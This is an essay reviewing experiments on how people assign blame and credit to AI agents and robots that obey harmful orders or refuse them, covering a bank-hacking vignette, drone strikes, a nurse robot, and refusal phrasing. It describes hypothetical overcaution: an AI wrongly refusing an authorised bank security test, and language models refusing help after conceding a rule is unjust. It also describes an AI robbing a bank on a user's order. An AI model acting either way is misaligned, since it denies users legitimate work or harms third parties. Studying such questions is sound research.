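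The bottom row is harder to explain, because participants blamed a man who chatted about his political hopes, which is not wrong, as much as the man who asked for quick money. They may have disapproved of confiding in such a powerful system, or assumed that anyone who turns up in legal proceedings must have done something wrong. Some may have left the slider near the middle because they were unsure. A rating near 50 in this study therefore does not mean that people thought the request for money was moderately wrong.

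The wording of the first version probably added to Henry's blame, because it called him "a malicious user" while the other versions called him simply a user. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this label from the effect of the order itself, and readers might well have judged someone who orders a bank robbery to be malicious without being told.

All the participants were native English speakers in Britain or the United States, recruited online, and they judged a single type of crime in which nobody was physically hurt. People might divide the blame differently if the AI had disabled a hospital's equipment, or if they lived in other countries. In Hamilton and Sanders, orders tended to excuse subordinates more in Moscow and Tokyo than in Washington, although the differences between cities were too small to be certain.

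### When the machine gives the order

In a third study, with 160 new participants, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. The AI tells Henry to make money by infiltrating the bank, and he finds the security flaws and moves the money. In the vague version, the AI tells him only to "generate money quickly", and hacking the bank is his idea.

| Blame, from 0 to 100 | Order-giver | Executor |
|---|---|---|
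| Henry orders the AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| The AI orders Henry to hack | 57 | 87 |
| Henry asks the AI for money and it chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI asks Henry for money and he chooses to hack | 26 | 94 |

The human who obeyed received 87 and the machine that obeyed received 47. This comparison does not show that obedience excuses machines but not people, because the swap changed who gave the order as well as who carried it out. The AI obeyed its user, whose instructions it exists to follow, while Henry obeyed a chatbot that had no authority over him and could not punish him for refusing. Obeying a chatbot is a much poorer excuse for robbing a bank than obeying an employer or commanding officer.

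The original and swapped conditions also differed in other ways. The explicit version of the swapped story called the AI "rogue", and readers had to accept that it wanted money for its own political campaign. The figures for the original roles came from the earlier study, whose participants were about seven years younger on average. In a cleaner test, a human boss would give the same order to a human employee and to an AI, and the same group of people would judge both.

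The existing figures allow a better comparison, which keeps the order-giver and executor the same and changes only whether the executor chose the crime or was told to commit it. The AI's figure fell 27 points, from 74 when it chose the crime to 47 when it obeyed an order. Henry's fell 7 points, from 94 to 87. The figures for subordinates in Hamilton and Sanders fell by between 19 and 37 points. So obeying a user excused the AI about as much as obeying a manager excuses a foreman, and Henry's small drop is the unusual result.

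This comparison is rough. Hamilton and Sanders asked about responsibility in 1993, not blame, and their subordinates who acted alone had received no instruction, whereas the AI had a vague one. Henry's 94 is also so close to the top of the scale that the true drop may be larger than the one measured. Still, the figures suggest that the relationship between the two parties matters a great deal. People may excuse a person or machine that obeys someone entitled to give it instructions.

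Being a machine also seems to reduce blame. When each chose the crime independently, the AI was rated 74 and Henry 94. The AI's low rating of 47 when it obeyed therefore appears to reflect two reductions of roughly similar size, about 20 points for being a machine and 27 for obeying. In Stuart and Kneer's potato-farm experiment, people also blamed a robot somewhat less than a human who did the same thing, although the gap was smaller.

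When the order named the crime, Henry's blame rating in the table was about 87 whether he gave the order or carried it out, and the AI's ratings in the two roles did not differ significantly. When the order was vague, whoever carried it out received more blame. People seem to put more of the blame on the human when both parties knowingly take part in the crime, and to blame the one who chose it when only one did.

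### Why an explicit order draws blame to the human

The culpable control model offers an explanation. In *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, Alicke (2000) argues that people examine a harmful event for signs of how much personal control each party had over it. Carro and Lagnado apply the model's three kinds of control. A party has control over its behaviour if it acted freely and on purpose, causal control if its actions were close to the harm and sufficient to produce it, and control over the outcome if it wanted and foresaw the result.

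With the vague request, the AI has all three, because it picked the crime, committed it and knew what would follow. Henry had no idea that he was setting off a robbery. An explicit order gives Henry control over the outcome, since he would hardly have named the bank unless he wanted its money. Participants' ratings of his foresight rose from 42 to 81. The AI still moves the money, so it keeps its causal control, but its control over its own behaviour is now doubtful because it appears to be carrying out Henry's choice. Its compliance also doesn't show that it wanted the money, because a system built to follow instructions can rob a bank without wanting anything.

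The same order excuses a human executor much less. Ben could have refused Adam's order, so his obedience suggests that he was willing to see Veronica hurt. On this account, the freer an executor seems to deviate from an order, the less of an excuse the order provides. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo report that people similarly hold someone less responsible for an act if another person manipulated them into it.

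Freedom from outside control cannot fully explain the blame, however. Participants blamed the AI that invented its own goal and the AI that Henry asked for money equally, even though the first was freer. A simpler explanation, that people blame whoever chose the crime, fits better because the AI chose it in both stories. Carro and Lagnado also did not ask participants how free they thought the AI was, so the link between freedom and blame is the researchers' interpretation of the ratings.

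Alicke's model also offers a less flattering explanation, which he calls blame validation. People react to the parties in a story before they weigh the evidence, and then tend to read the evidence in a way that supports blaming whoever provoked the worst reaction. In the bank story, this would mean that participants disliked Henry, the malicious user, and then played down the AI's control because they had already decided to blame him. The AI's perceived lack of freedom would then be a result of the low blame it received, not the cause.

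The foresight ratings fit this explanation quite well. Participants rated the AI's foresight at 69 when it thought of the hack itself but only 52 when Henry ordered it. An agent explicitly told to infiltrate bank accounts would almost certainly foresee that the accounts would lose money, so the order should not have lowered the rating if participants were judging only what the AI was in a position to know. But they may instead have assumed that an obedient machine does not think ahead at all, in which case the explanation based on freedom could still hold. The ratings are consistent with either possibility.

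### Three harder orders

The culpable control model is easy to apply when someone explicitly orders a machine to commit a crime. In practice, users are often less direct, and AI systems sometimes refuse.

Henry's request for quick money was vague because he had nothing illegal in mind, but superiors can also be vague about a crime they expect. The officers above Calley gave few or no instructions about civilians, and the army's own investigators thought this had left room for grave misunderstandings. No court convicted those officers, but most of the public thought Calley was taking the blame for people above him. A vague order therefore seems to protect the order-giver only as long as people believe he did not expect the harm. If Henry's agent had already robbed a bank for him, a second request for quick money would suggest that he expected another robbery. In *Causal deviance and the ascription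 of intent and blame*, Rogers, Alicke and colleagues apply the model to cases where observers cannot be sure what someone intended.

A vague order does little to reduce the blame an executor receives. The factory manager whose vice president told him to save money was rated 85 for responsibility, while the foreman ordered to dump the waste was rated 73. The AI was rated 74 for blame when it had to think of the crime itself and 47 when Henry named it. The manager's higher rank may explain some of the first difference, but in both comparisons the executor with the vaguer order received the higher rating.

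Carro and Lagnado did not test orders that obviously imply something illegal. Suppose Henry tells an AI that he needs a million dollars by morning, does not care where it comes from and does not want to know. The model implies heavy blame for both. Henry expects and accepts a crime, so his blame rating should be well over 50. The AI still chooses which crime to commit, so its rating should stay near 74. In the closest human case, Adam was rated 85 when he ordered a beating and Ben killed the victim, only seven points less than when he ordered the killing.

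My Lai also shows how a hint can leave the order-giver room to deny what he meant. Calley first told a soldier named Paul Meadlo that he knew "what to do with" a group of villagers. Meadlo kept guarding them. Calley came back, asked why they were not dead and said he wanted them dead, and then both men fired. Had Meadlo fired after the first instruction, Calley could have said that he had meant something else. A user whose AI agent acts too readily on a hint has the same defence, and a record of the conversation would not settle what he meant.

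If people blame an obedient AI less because they think it had no choice, they should blame it more once they learn that it did. If participants read that the same system had refused an identical request from another user the day before, its blame rating should rise from 47 towards the 74 it received for choosing the crime itself. Similar evidence hurt Calley's defence at his court-martial. He needed the jury to believe that an ordinary soldier could not have been expected to see that the orders were unlawful, but ordinary soldiers under his command had seen it and refused.

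Henry's blame should not fall just because the AI's rises. He wanted the robbery as much as before, and participants rate him and the AI separately. But if he got round the AI's refusal by pretending to work for the bank's security team, the AI would resemble the manipulated people in Murray and Lombrozo's research, and its blame should fall again.

Telling participants that the system could refuse would be easy and would help decide between the two explanations of the original result. If perceived freedom explains it, the AI's blame should rise substantially. If participants were mainly justifying their dislike of Henry, the AI's blame should change less, because Henry is still the villain. Current systems refuse many harmful requests, and people who have seen such refusals may no longer assume that an obedient AI had no choice. In all of Carro and Lagnado's stories, however, the AI never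 refuses and the bank loses its money.

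## When the machine refuses: disobedience judged right or wrong

Few people would blame an AI agent for refusing to rob a bank, but people might well object if it refused to help a surgeon in the middle of an operation. Disobedience alone therefore doesn't determine how people judge the agent. Researchers have mostly tested refusal with orders that are careless or that many people would defend. None of the experiments below has a machine refuse a plainly unlawful order, so they apply to the bank robbery only by analogy.

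### A missile strike with a child nearby

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, asked people to judge a decision about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the missile would risk a child's life, and cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack. Superiors had already approved the strike. Depending on the version, a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI made the decision, and either launched or cancelled the strike. The first of the three studies had 720 participants.

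For each of the three agents, more than 80% of participants said that the agent should launch. But they blamed the human pilot relatively more for cancelling than for launching, and the machine relatively less.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people blame the pilot 40 out of 100 for launching and 52 for cancelling, but blame the AI 40 for either decision. Cancelling then adds 12 points to the pilot's blame and none to the AI's. Statisticians call the difference between these two increases an interaction. The actual interaction was d = 0.22, where d is the difference as a fraction of the typical spread in people's answers. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small. A second study, with 549 participants, found the same pattern at d = 0.26.

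In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, Laakasuo (2023) summarises the result in terms of disobedience, writing that people blamed the AI about equally for both decisions, and blamed it less than the pilot for disobeying an order to launch. "Order" may be too strong, because superiors in the story had approved the strike, which allowed the pilot to fire but didn't require it. Some participants may have thought the pilot was free to cancel. If so, people would probably blame a human more for openly defying a direct command than they did in these studies.

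Since more than 80% favoured the strike, most of those who read about a cancellation were judging a choice they disagreed with. The studies therefore show how people judge a machine that refuses a popular, authorised order, but not how they judge one that refuses an order they think is a crime.

### Why people blamed the pilot for cancelling

Malle and his co-authors attribute the result to the place each agent seems to hold in an organisation. A pilot belongs to a chain of command, so superiors' approval helps to justify a launch. A pilot who cancels lacks that justification and also defies the superiors. People are less ready to see a machine as part of such a structure, so superiors' approval does less to excuse an AI that launches, and an AI that cancels is not seen as letting anyone down. This fits the Path Model, in which a good reason for an intentional act reduces the blame for it.

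In a third study, with 556 participants, Malle and colleagues tested the explanation by freeing both the human and the machine from their superiors' orders. If the pilot's extra blame comes from defying superiors, it should shrink when there are no orders to defy. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports that the difference between human and machine did shrink.

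They also mention the rival explanation that people may accept whatever an AI decides because they think computers make better decisions than humans. But general trust in computers would lower the AI's blame for launching as well as for cancelling, so it could not produce an interaction by itself. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) suggest that people find more justifications for a pilot than for an AI because they can imagine what the pilot goes through when making such a decision but cannot imagine the AI's experience. This could be true alongside the chain-of-command explanation.

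The blame ratings leave out many participants. Only 72% were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, and only 51% about the drone, perhaps because a drone sounds more like a vehicle than a decision-maker. Researchers in this field identify the objectors by reading participants' written explanations. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) describes excluding people who called a robot "just a robot" or shifted the blame to its designers. That makes sense in a study of how people judge machines, but it removes the participants most likely to blame the vendor. The drone studies therefore cannot show how much people would blame the company that built the AI for a cancelled strike.

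If the chain of command explains the pilot's extra blame for cancelling, that extra blame should disappear when the order is unlawful. Suppose the commanders had told the pilot to fire at the child. The pilot would have a legal duty to refuse, so cancelling would no longer look like a breach of duty, and the commanders' approval would no longer justify launching. Attitudes to machines may also have changed since 2017. Many people now work with AI agents that take instructions from an employer, so they may find it easier to see a machine as part of a chain of command and therefore blame it more for cancelling a legitimate strike.

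### Holding back when nobody has given an order

An agent that cancels a strike disobeys its superiors, but it also does not intervene. Researchers can isolate the effect of inaction on people's judgments by using a story that contains no order.

Komatsu and colleagues asked people to imagine a coal mine where a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. A repairman or a repair robot can switch the train onto a side rail, which would save the four but kill a miner working there. The repairman or robot has no orders and either switches the train or does nothing.

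In the first experiment, 503 people in Japan judged this story. In the second, 712 people in Japan and 422 in the United States judged a harsher version, in which the agent can stop the train only by opening a chute that drops a worker to his death. The researchers had already used the mine story in an American study from 2015, whose results appear in Scheutz and Malle's earlier paper, also called *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*

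| Average blame, from 0 to 100 | Human acts | Robot acts | Human holds back | Robot holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American study of 2015 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 29 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, switch, Japan | 38 | 36 | 22 | 30 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, chute, both countries | 41 | 42 | 14 | 24 |

In all three studies, people blamed the robot more than the human for holding back. The gap widened to almost 17 points among participants in the chute experiment who had said beforehand that opening the chute was permissible, and who were therefore more likely to see holding back as a failure. The gap was not significant among the American participants in that experiment alone, but Komatsu and colleagues cite a series of American studies, with more than 3,000 participants in total, that found the same pattern on average.

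The pattern depends on how the story presents the death. Scheutz and Malle gave 199 people a version in which hitting the lone miner slows the train, so the agent uses one person's death to save the others. The difference between human and robot disappeared, with average ratings of 42 for acting and 22 for holding back, whichever agent participants judged. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) found that participants blamed robot advisers more than human ones, with averages of 5.3 and 3.4 when the advice was to do nothing and 4.2 and 3.3 when it was to act. The evidence that advice to do nothing widened the gap was inconclusive.

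In the drone studies, people blamed the AI less than the pilot for cancelling a strike that most of them wanted. If they simply disliked passive machines, they should have blamed the AI more. The most likely reason they blamed the pilot more is that the pilot was defying superiors, whereas the repairman in the mine had no instructions to defy. The stories also differ in their setting and in how certain the deaths are, so the comparison supports the chain-of-command explanation without proving it.

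The mine experiments help show how small the effect in the drone studies was. In the first Japanese experiment, an interaction of 0.18 corresponded to a difference of about ten points between the two gaps. If answers in the drone studies were similarly spread out, an interaction of 0.22 would correspond to only a slightly larger difference.

### A nurse ordered to medicate by force

Most participants in the drone studies agreed with the order. Laakasuo and colleagues tested an order that is much easier to object to. In their story, set in 2035, a patient in involuntary treatment refuses a medicine. The chief physician tells the nurse, who is either a woman called Lena or an advanced robot, that the patient must take it. The nurse knows, from experience or from a medical database, that the drug is not absolutely necessary. The nurse then either forces the patient to take it or disobeys and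 respects the patient's wishes.

This is closer to a harmful order than the missile strike is, but it is still not plainly unlawful. A reasonable person could side with the physician, because the patient is in involuntary treatment, the physician means to help, and the story includes a warning that ignoring a physician's instructions might endanger lives.

Participants rated the nurse's conduct on ten statements, each from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one moral approval score. Each effect size below is the share of the variation in those scores that the effect explains, after setting aside what the other factors explain. The last column shows how many points lower the robot scored than the human when both used force.

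| Study | Participants | Also varied | Effect of obeying or refusing | Interaction with type of nurse | Robot's lower score for using force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135 | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 981 | Nurse competent or incompetent | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.58 and 0.68 |
| 4 | 267 | Patient lives or dies | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.56 and 0.70 |
| 5 | 500 | Physician human or AI | 0.17 | 0.06 | About 0.7 |

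Laakasuo and colleagues report 1.44 for Study 5. This appears to be the sum of the gaps under the two kinds of physician, so the table shows half that value.

Overall, participants approved more of nurses who refused than of nurses who used force. They generally approved of the robot's refusal about as much as the human's, but when the nurse obeyed the order and used force, they judged the robot more harshly. This differs from the bank case, where people seemed to excuse an obedient machine partly because it was a machine.

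The nurse's competence changed how people judged a human's refusal. Participants' approval of an incompetent human nurse was 0.35 points higher when she obeyed than when she refused, presumably because they did not trust her to overrule a physician. This reversal did not appear for an incompetent robot. A further experiment with 403 people, recruited through Finnish student unions, described the nurse as popular or unpopular and found a similar reversal for the unpopular human. It found no significant overall preference for refusal, so that preference is less consistent than it appears in the table.

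Study 5 replaced the physician giving the orders with an AI. Participants still judged the robot more harshly than the human for using force, so having a human in charge does not explain that gap. They approved of refusal somewhat more when the order came from an AI, but this accounted for only about 1% of the variation. The robot that defied an AI physician received the most approval. An order from an AI seems to carry less authority than one from a human, which may also explain why obeying a chatbot did so little to excuse Henry for robbing the bank.

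### What the nurse experiments measured

Approval is not the opposite of blame, and the approval score may exaggerate the preference for refusal. Five of the ten statements concern how the nurse treated the patient, such as whether the nurse was insensitive, inhumane or respectful of the patient's rights. Even someone who agreed with the physician would have to admit that forcing medicine on a patient is not very respectful. Other statements favour obedience, such as whether the nurse did what was best for the patient's health, but a single average hides any difference between ratings of the two kinds.

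Laakasuo and colleagues also asked who was responsible but left those results for a separate publication. Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) reported in *Ethics 4.0* that participants held the human nurse more morally responsible than the robot, whatever the nurse decided. People can therefore disapprove more of a robot than of a human for using force, yet hold the robot less responsible.

Interviews with 30 residents of Finnish care homes, whose average age was 80, suggest who people think bears the rest of the responsibility. The residents heard only the version in which the robot uses force. Two-thirds held the physician or the robot's programmer responsible, and many insisted that the robot itself was not. When the interviewer asked them to imagine a human nurse instead, about half said the nurse would be responsible, but they still put a great deal of responsibility on the physician.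 Some found the robot more frightening because a patient could not reason with it. A 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could at least ask the physician what the order meant.

The experiments do not show what people disliked about the obedient robot. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of moral principles. But participants may have objected to a machine using physical force on a patient, and might have objected just as much if it had acted without an order. Testing this would require a version of the experiment in which nobody gives the robot an order.

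### Overruling a patient without force

Soares and colleagues adapted the story for 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, and removed the use of force. In their version, Lena, again a nurse or a robot, cares for a patient at home who refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. She then says either that she respects the patient's decision or that she does not accept it and the patient will have to take the medicine.

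Their story contains no order that Lena could refuse. She "follows medical instructions", but nobody tells her to overrule this patient, and respecting the patient's decision does not clearly defy anyone. The study therefore measures what people think of respecting a patient's wishes, and its results apply to disobedience only indirectly.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Respects the patient's decision | Does not accept it |
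|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Participants found it more acceptable to respect the patient's decision, as in Laakasuo's experiments, but unlike in those experiments, they did not judge the robot more harshly than the human for overruling the patient. This supports the idea that people had objected to a robot using force rather than to its obedience. The evidence is indirect, because the two sets of experiments also differed in country, wording and whether a physician had given an order. The patient in the Soares story had no mental impairment, whereas the Finnish patient was in involuntary treatment.

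As in the Finnish experiments, participants held the human more responsible (4.44 on average) than the robot (3.30). They also saw the agent that gave way to the patient as kinder but slightly less competent and trustworthy. A refusal that stops treatment that would have helped may have the same mixed effect, so people could admire the machine's motives and still prefer another machine for the job.

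### How a machine refuses

Lena gives the patient reasons, but the robots in the other stories act without speaking to anyone. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, compared two ways of explaining a refusal. They gave 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, ten short stories in which someone asks a robot to do something clearly risky. In one, a supervisor tells it to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either lifts the crate anyway, refuses and expresses worry that someone could get hurt (an "empathic" refusal), or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly (a "constructive" refusal).

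On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average trust in the robot was 2.84 when it complied, 6.11 when it gave an empathic refusal and 6.20 when it gave a constructive one. They thought constructive refusals were the safest and empathic ones the most empathetic. The gap between complying and refusing is very large, but the orders were easy to judge because lifting the crate was dangerous and leaving it on the floor had almost no downside.

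Participants also rated how much blame the robot would deserve if something went wrong. Kuzmenko and Shvai used the answers to build a statistical model but published no average blame ratings, so the study cannot show whether refusing reduces blame. The blame question is also hard to answer for a refusal, because participants have to guess what might go wrong if the robot leaves the crate alone.

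The study also cannot show that explaining a refusal makes it more acceptable, because no robot refused without explaining. Participants may have trusted the robots for not lifting the crate, regardless of the explanation. Kuzmenko and Shvai later built a computer simulation for training robots in which an unexplained refusal worsens the user's mood, but no participant had rated one.

Their review of earlier research offers some support for refusing tactfully. It cites *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), by Jackson, Wen and Williams, as evidence that wording matters when a robot rejects an unethical command. It also cites *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (2022), by Briggs and colleagues, for the finding that empathy combined with an explanation or an alternative can soften people's reactions and keep them cooperating. However, a user's annoyance is different from an onlooker's blame. If an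 agent politely declines to rob a bank, its user may be furious even though onlookers approve.

Malle and Scheutz suggest that explanations might matter more for machines than for people, because observers readily think of justifications for a human but a machine has to state its own. An explanation should therefore help most when observers don't know the reason for a refusal. If an AI cancels a strike and reports only the cancellation, its commanders may assume that it malfunctioned. If it also reports that a child is near the target, they can judge the decision on its merits. Participants in the drone studies already knew about the child, so the AI had little to explain.

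### What decides the verdict

Whether observers think the order is wrong seems to matter most. When most people supported the strike, they blamed a pilot relatively more for cancelling it. When the order was to medicate a patient by force, participants generally approved of refusal. Differences between participants in the mine experiment also suggest this, since those who had thought it permissible to act blamed the robot especially heavily relative to the human.

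The harm caused by refusing could explain much of the same evidence. Cancelling the strike might have allowed a terrorist attack, whereas the patient could manage without the drug and the crate could stay where it was. The order people supported was therefore also the one whose refusal risked the most harm. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the order the same and change only what happens if the machine refuses it.

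Study 4 of the nurse experiments came closest to doing so. In half of its stories, the patient died the next day. Participants approved less of the nurse in those stories, whether the nurse had used force or refused, but they still preferred refusal. But the patient died of a sudden illness that the story did not connect to the missed medicine. If the patient had died because a robot withheld a drug that the physician had rightly called essential, approval of the refusal would probably have fallen much further.

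When an AI mistakenly refuses a legitimate order, the order was harmless and the refusal may do serious damage. Suppose a bank asks an AI agent to test its security, and the agent refuses because the request looks like preparation for a robbery. A month later, thieves get in through a weakness that the test would have found. Onlookers know that the order was legitimate and that refusing it left the bank exposed, and both facts count against the agent.

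The experiments conflict on whether people would blame the agent more than a human employee who made the same mistake. The drone studies suggest that they would blame it less, because they expect employees, more than machines, to follow their superiors, but the mine experiments suggest that they would blame it more, because people are less forgiving of a robot that stands by. The drone studies are the better guide if onlookers focus on the bank's instruction, since the mine experiments involved no order. But if the robbery makes onlookers forget the instruction and ask only why the agent did nothing, they may judge it more as people judged the robot in the mine.

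Under the Path Model, the agent's blame for this unintended loss should depend on whether it had an obligation to help and could have known that the order was legitimate. An agent that could not confirm the bank's permission has a reasonable excuse. The excuse would be stronger if the agent had said what evidence would change its mind, such as a signed authorisation from the bank. If the bank then failed to supply the document, some of the blame for the delay would pass to the bank.

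An explanation can also make a refusal look worse. Pattison and colleagues found that language models often refused to help people evade an unjust rule even after acknowledging what was wrong with it. If an agent told the bank it believed the test was authorised but still refused, it could no longer claim to have made an honest mistake.

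## Who gets credit for a refusal

People will probably approve when an AI agent refuses to rob a bank, but they can approve of the outcome without giving anyone credit for it, just as they can be glad that a locked door stopped a burglar without admiring the door. Some credit might be due to the machine or its vendor, but also to the firm that runs the agent or to an engineer who insisted on the restriction that stopped the theft.

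### Why credit is not blame in reverse

Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro (2020), in *A Theory of Moral Praise*, define moral praise as a judgment of someone's good conduct and character, especially conduct that goes beyond duty. They argue that people are careful with blame because blaming an innocent person can ruin a life or provoke retaliation, whereas mistaken praise does little harm. People therefore look closely at cause, intention and damage before they blame. When they praise, they care more about whether a good deed shows that they could rely on the person in future.

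People's judgments depend less on the size of a benefit than on the size of a harm. They judge breaking a promise to be worse than keeping it, but exceeding a promise to be no better than keeping it. If refusals work the same way, an agent that refuses to empty a hospital's payroll account should earn little more credit than one that refuses to empty a few savings accounts, even though obeying would bring much more blame in the hospital case.

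Inaction also reduces praise less than might be expected, which matters because a refusal means not doing something. In an experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, participants gave similar praise to someone who jumped in front of a runaway cart and someone who stayed in its path. But they blamed a person who dodged the cart, so that it hit others, more than one who failed to jump in its way.

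People who credit a machine for refusing a harmful order have to answer the objection that it could not help refusing. Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey (2003), in *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise*, tested how control affects praise and blame when the agent is human. They had 189 Yale students read stories in which, for example, a man pays an elderly woman's $50 grocery bill or walks out on a $50 restaurant bill, either after careful thought or on an overwhelming urge. Acting on the urge reduced blame for the bad acts but did not significantly reduce praise for the good ones. Praise was also weaker overall, averaging 1.5 against 2.5 for blame on a scale where 4 was the most extreme judgment. Guglielmo and Malle (2019), in *Asymmetric morality*, also report that blame is more extreme than praise.

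Pizarro and colleagues explain the result by saying that observers assume a man who loses his temper wishes he hadn't, while a man overcome by sympathy is content to be that way. In a second experiment, with 47 students, participants praised a man less for acting on a generous impulse when the story said he would rather not have had it.

So people may still give a machine some credit for a refusal it could not control, if they think it endorses the refusal. Chatbots often give the opposite impression. A chatbot that says it would love to help but its rules forbid it sounds like the man who regrets his own generosity. However, Pizarro and colleagues studied only human characters, and people may not think a machine has any attitude toward its own impulses.

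The larger obstacle to credit is that people are expected not to steal, and doing what is expected earns less praise. Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro (2024), in *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required*, asked 150 Americans each to name one act that is a duty and one that goes beyond duty. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the praise deserved at 3.84 for doing the duty and 5.53 for going beyond it. They rated the blame deserved for failing to act at 4.81 and 3.26, respectively. A bank clerk who doesn't steal has done only what everyone expects, and so has an agent that refuses to steal.

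The soldiers who refused to shoot at My Lai were also only doing their duty, but they took a risk by defying an officer in a war zone. Anderson and colleagues report that people give more praise for acts that take effort or sacrifice. A machine ordinarily risks nothing by refusing, so its refusal should look more like the clerk's honesty than the soldiers' courage.

### A fixed rule and a considered refusal

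Suppose two AI agents receive the order to empty the accounts and neither carries it out, so the customers keep their savings. The first has a rule, written by the vendor's engineers, that blocks any transfer from an account the user cannot prove he owns. The second has no such rule, but declines after considering who would lose money and whether the man might have the bank's permission.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, describe two ways to build a machine that can refuse orders. The machine can reject every order on a list fixed in advance, which is simple but not very robust. Or, when something about an order raises a concern, it can check whether the order is feasible, safe, lawful, ethical and efficient.

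The second agent has a stronger claim to credit in its own right, because it recognised the harm and refused for that reason. On Altehenger and colleagues' theory, a machine would be praiseworthy because of its concern for victims. The first agent would also have refused a man who was moving his sick mother's money, with her permission, to pay for her care, so its refusal doesn't show whether it cares about anyone.

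Deliberation can also count against an agent. Anderson and colleagues report that observers praise quick moral decisions more than hesitant ones, because hesitation suggests mixed motives. If the second agent's visible reasoning considers the profits of bank robbery at length before it declines, people may admire it less than an agent that refuses at once. Someone who saw only the first agent's instant refusal, and didn't know about the rule, might even think that agent had the firmer character.

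Some people will credit neither agent, because they see a refusing machine as a product working as designed. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues had 27 students tell a robot to knock down a tower of cans, and the robot protested. Twenty made it knock the tower down anyway. When asked what it meant for the robot to be "supposed to" obey, about 13 said that someone had designed or programmed it to. People who think a robot's duty to obey comes from its designers may well think its refusals do too.

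The vendor's claim to credit is strongest when its engineers wrote the rule, because they foresaw this kind of theft and decided that the agent should not take part. Research on collaboration also supports the vendor's claim in this case. *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness* (Gary, 2014) reviews evidence that people value ideas above labour when they assign credit, and that children do so by the age of six. Under a fixed rule, the vendor supplied the idea and the machine supplied only the labour. The vendor's claim is weaker when the machine considered the order and refused it, because the vendor trained a system that tends to make good decisions but did not make this one.

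Self-interest weakens a vendor's claim to credit, because refusals protect it from lawsuits and reassure customers. According to Anderson and colleagues, people give less praise for a good deed that benefits the doer, sometimes less than if the doer had done nothing. People also give less praise to those who brag about their good deeds. A company that advertises how often its product refuses criminals may therefore lose some of the credit it seeks.

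A person who made a sacrifice to get the restriction in place has a better claim to credit than either the machine or the company. Imagine an engineer who held up the agent's release until it reliably refused such orders, and who lost a promotion over the delay. People praise effort, sacrifice and unselfish motives, and she showed all three, even though she wasn't involved when the order arrived. A company can also make a sacrifice by giving up revenue, as Anthropic did when it refused some military uses of its models. But onlookers seldom hear about the engineer, since news of a failed robbery is more likely to mention the agent and the company.

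The operator may also share the credit if it could have overruled the machine. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that users should be able to override refusals made on legal or ethical grounds if they understand what norm they are breaking and accept liability for it. Suppose the man gives his order at work and his manager gets a request to override the agent's refusal. If she leaves the refusal in place, she has refused as well, and she may lose a client or a bonus as a result.

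Better records would help with some of this by showing who wrote a rule and who left it switched on. But *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that in joint work with AI, a record of each party's contribution cannot determine whether the machine's part should reduce the human's credit. In the bank case there is little reason it should, because the engineer's sacrifice was just as great whether the agent later applied her rule or used its own judgment.

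### Credit for machines in ordinary work

Experiments on how people credit machines and their human partners concern ordinary tasks, such as writing and design, and none of those below involves a moral refusal. As early as 2006, Kim and Hinds examined in *Who Should I Blame?* how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect how people explain what happens when they work with it.

Gary studied how autonomy affects the credit people give Robovie, the humanoid robot that withheld a prize from students in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues. In one of her four studies, 80 adults watched a video of a person and Robovie working together on a creative task. Half read that the robot acted on its own, and half that a human controlled it remotely. Those who read that it acted on its own saw more of a mind in it, and this accounted statistically for the additional credit they gave it. In a third study,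 with 240 adults, speech mattered most for the impression of a mind. By analogy, an agent that explains a refusal in its own words should get more credit than one that displays a standard error message.

In Gary's last study, with 48 adults, participants were willing to say that a robot could be in an unfair situation but denied that it could experience unfairness. Someone might therefore think that a machine deserves credit for a refusal but would not benefit from praise.

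People readily share credit with machines they work alongside. In one exercise, pairs of people joined a robot to decide what they would need to survive in a desert, and the experimenters arranged for one task to succeed and another to fail. Participants gave the robot more credit than they gave themselves and about as much as they gave the other human, but they blamed the robot more than the other human. Participants may have given themselves less credit out of modesty, which would not affect an onlooker's judgment.

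*Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023) argues that carelessness is enough to earn blame for a bad result, but credit for a good one requires effort, talent or sacrifice. AI tools reduce the effort, so their users should find credit harder to earn but remain just as open to blame.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, tested this with 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read one version of a story in which a character called Robin quickly skims a blog post and then publishes it. Robin wrote the post without AI, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model personalised on Robin's own earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

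| Points more or less than for writing by hand | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, standard model | −18.5 | −24.7 | −11.8 |
| Credit, personalised model | −4.2 | −7.2 | −6.7 |
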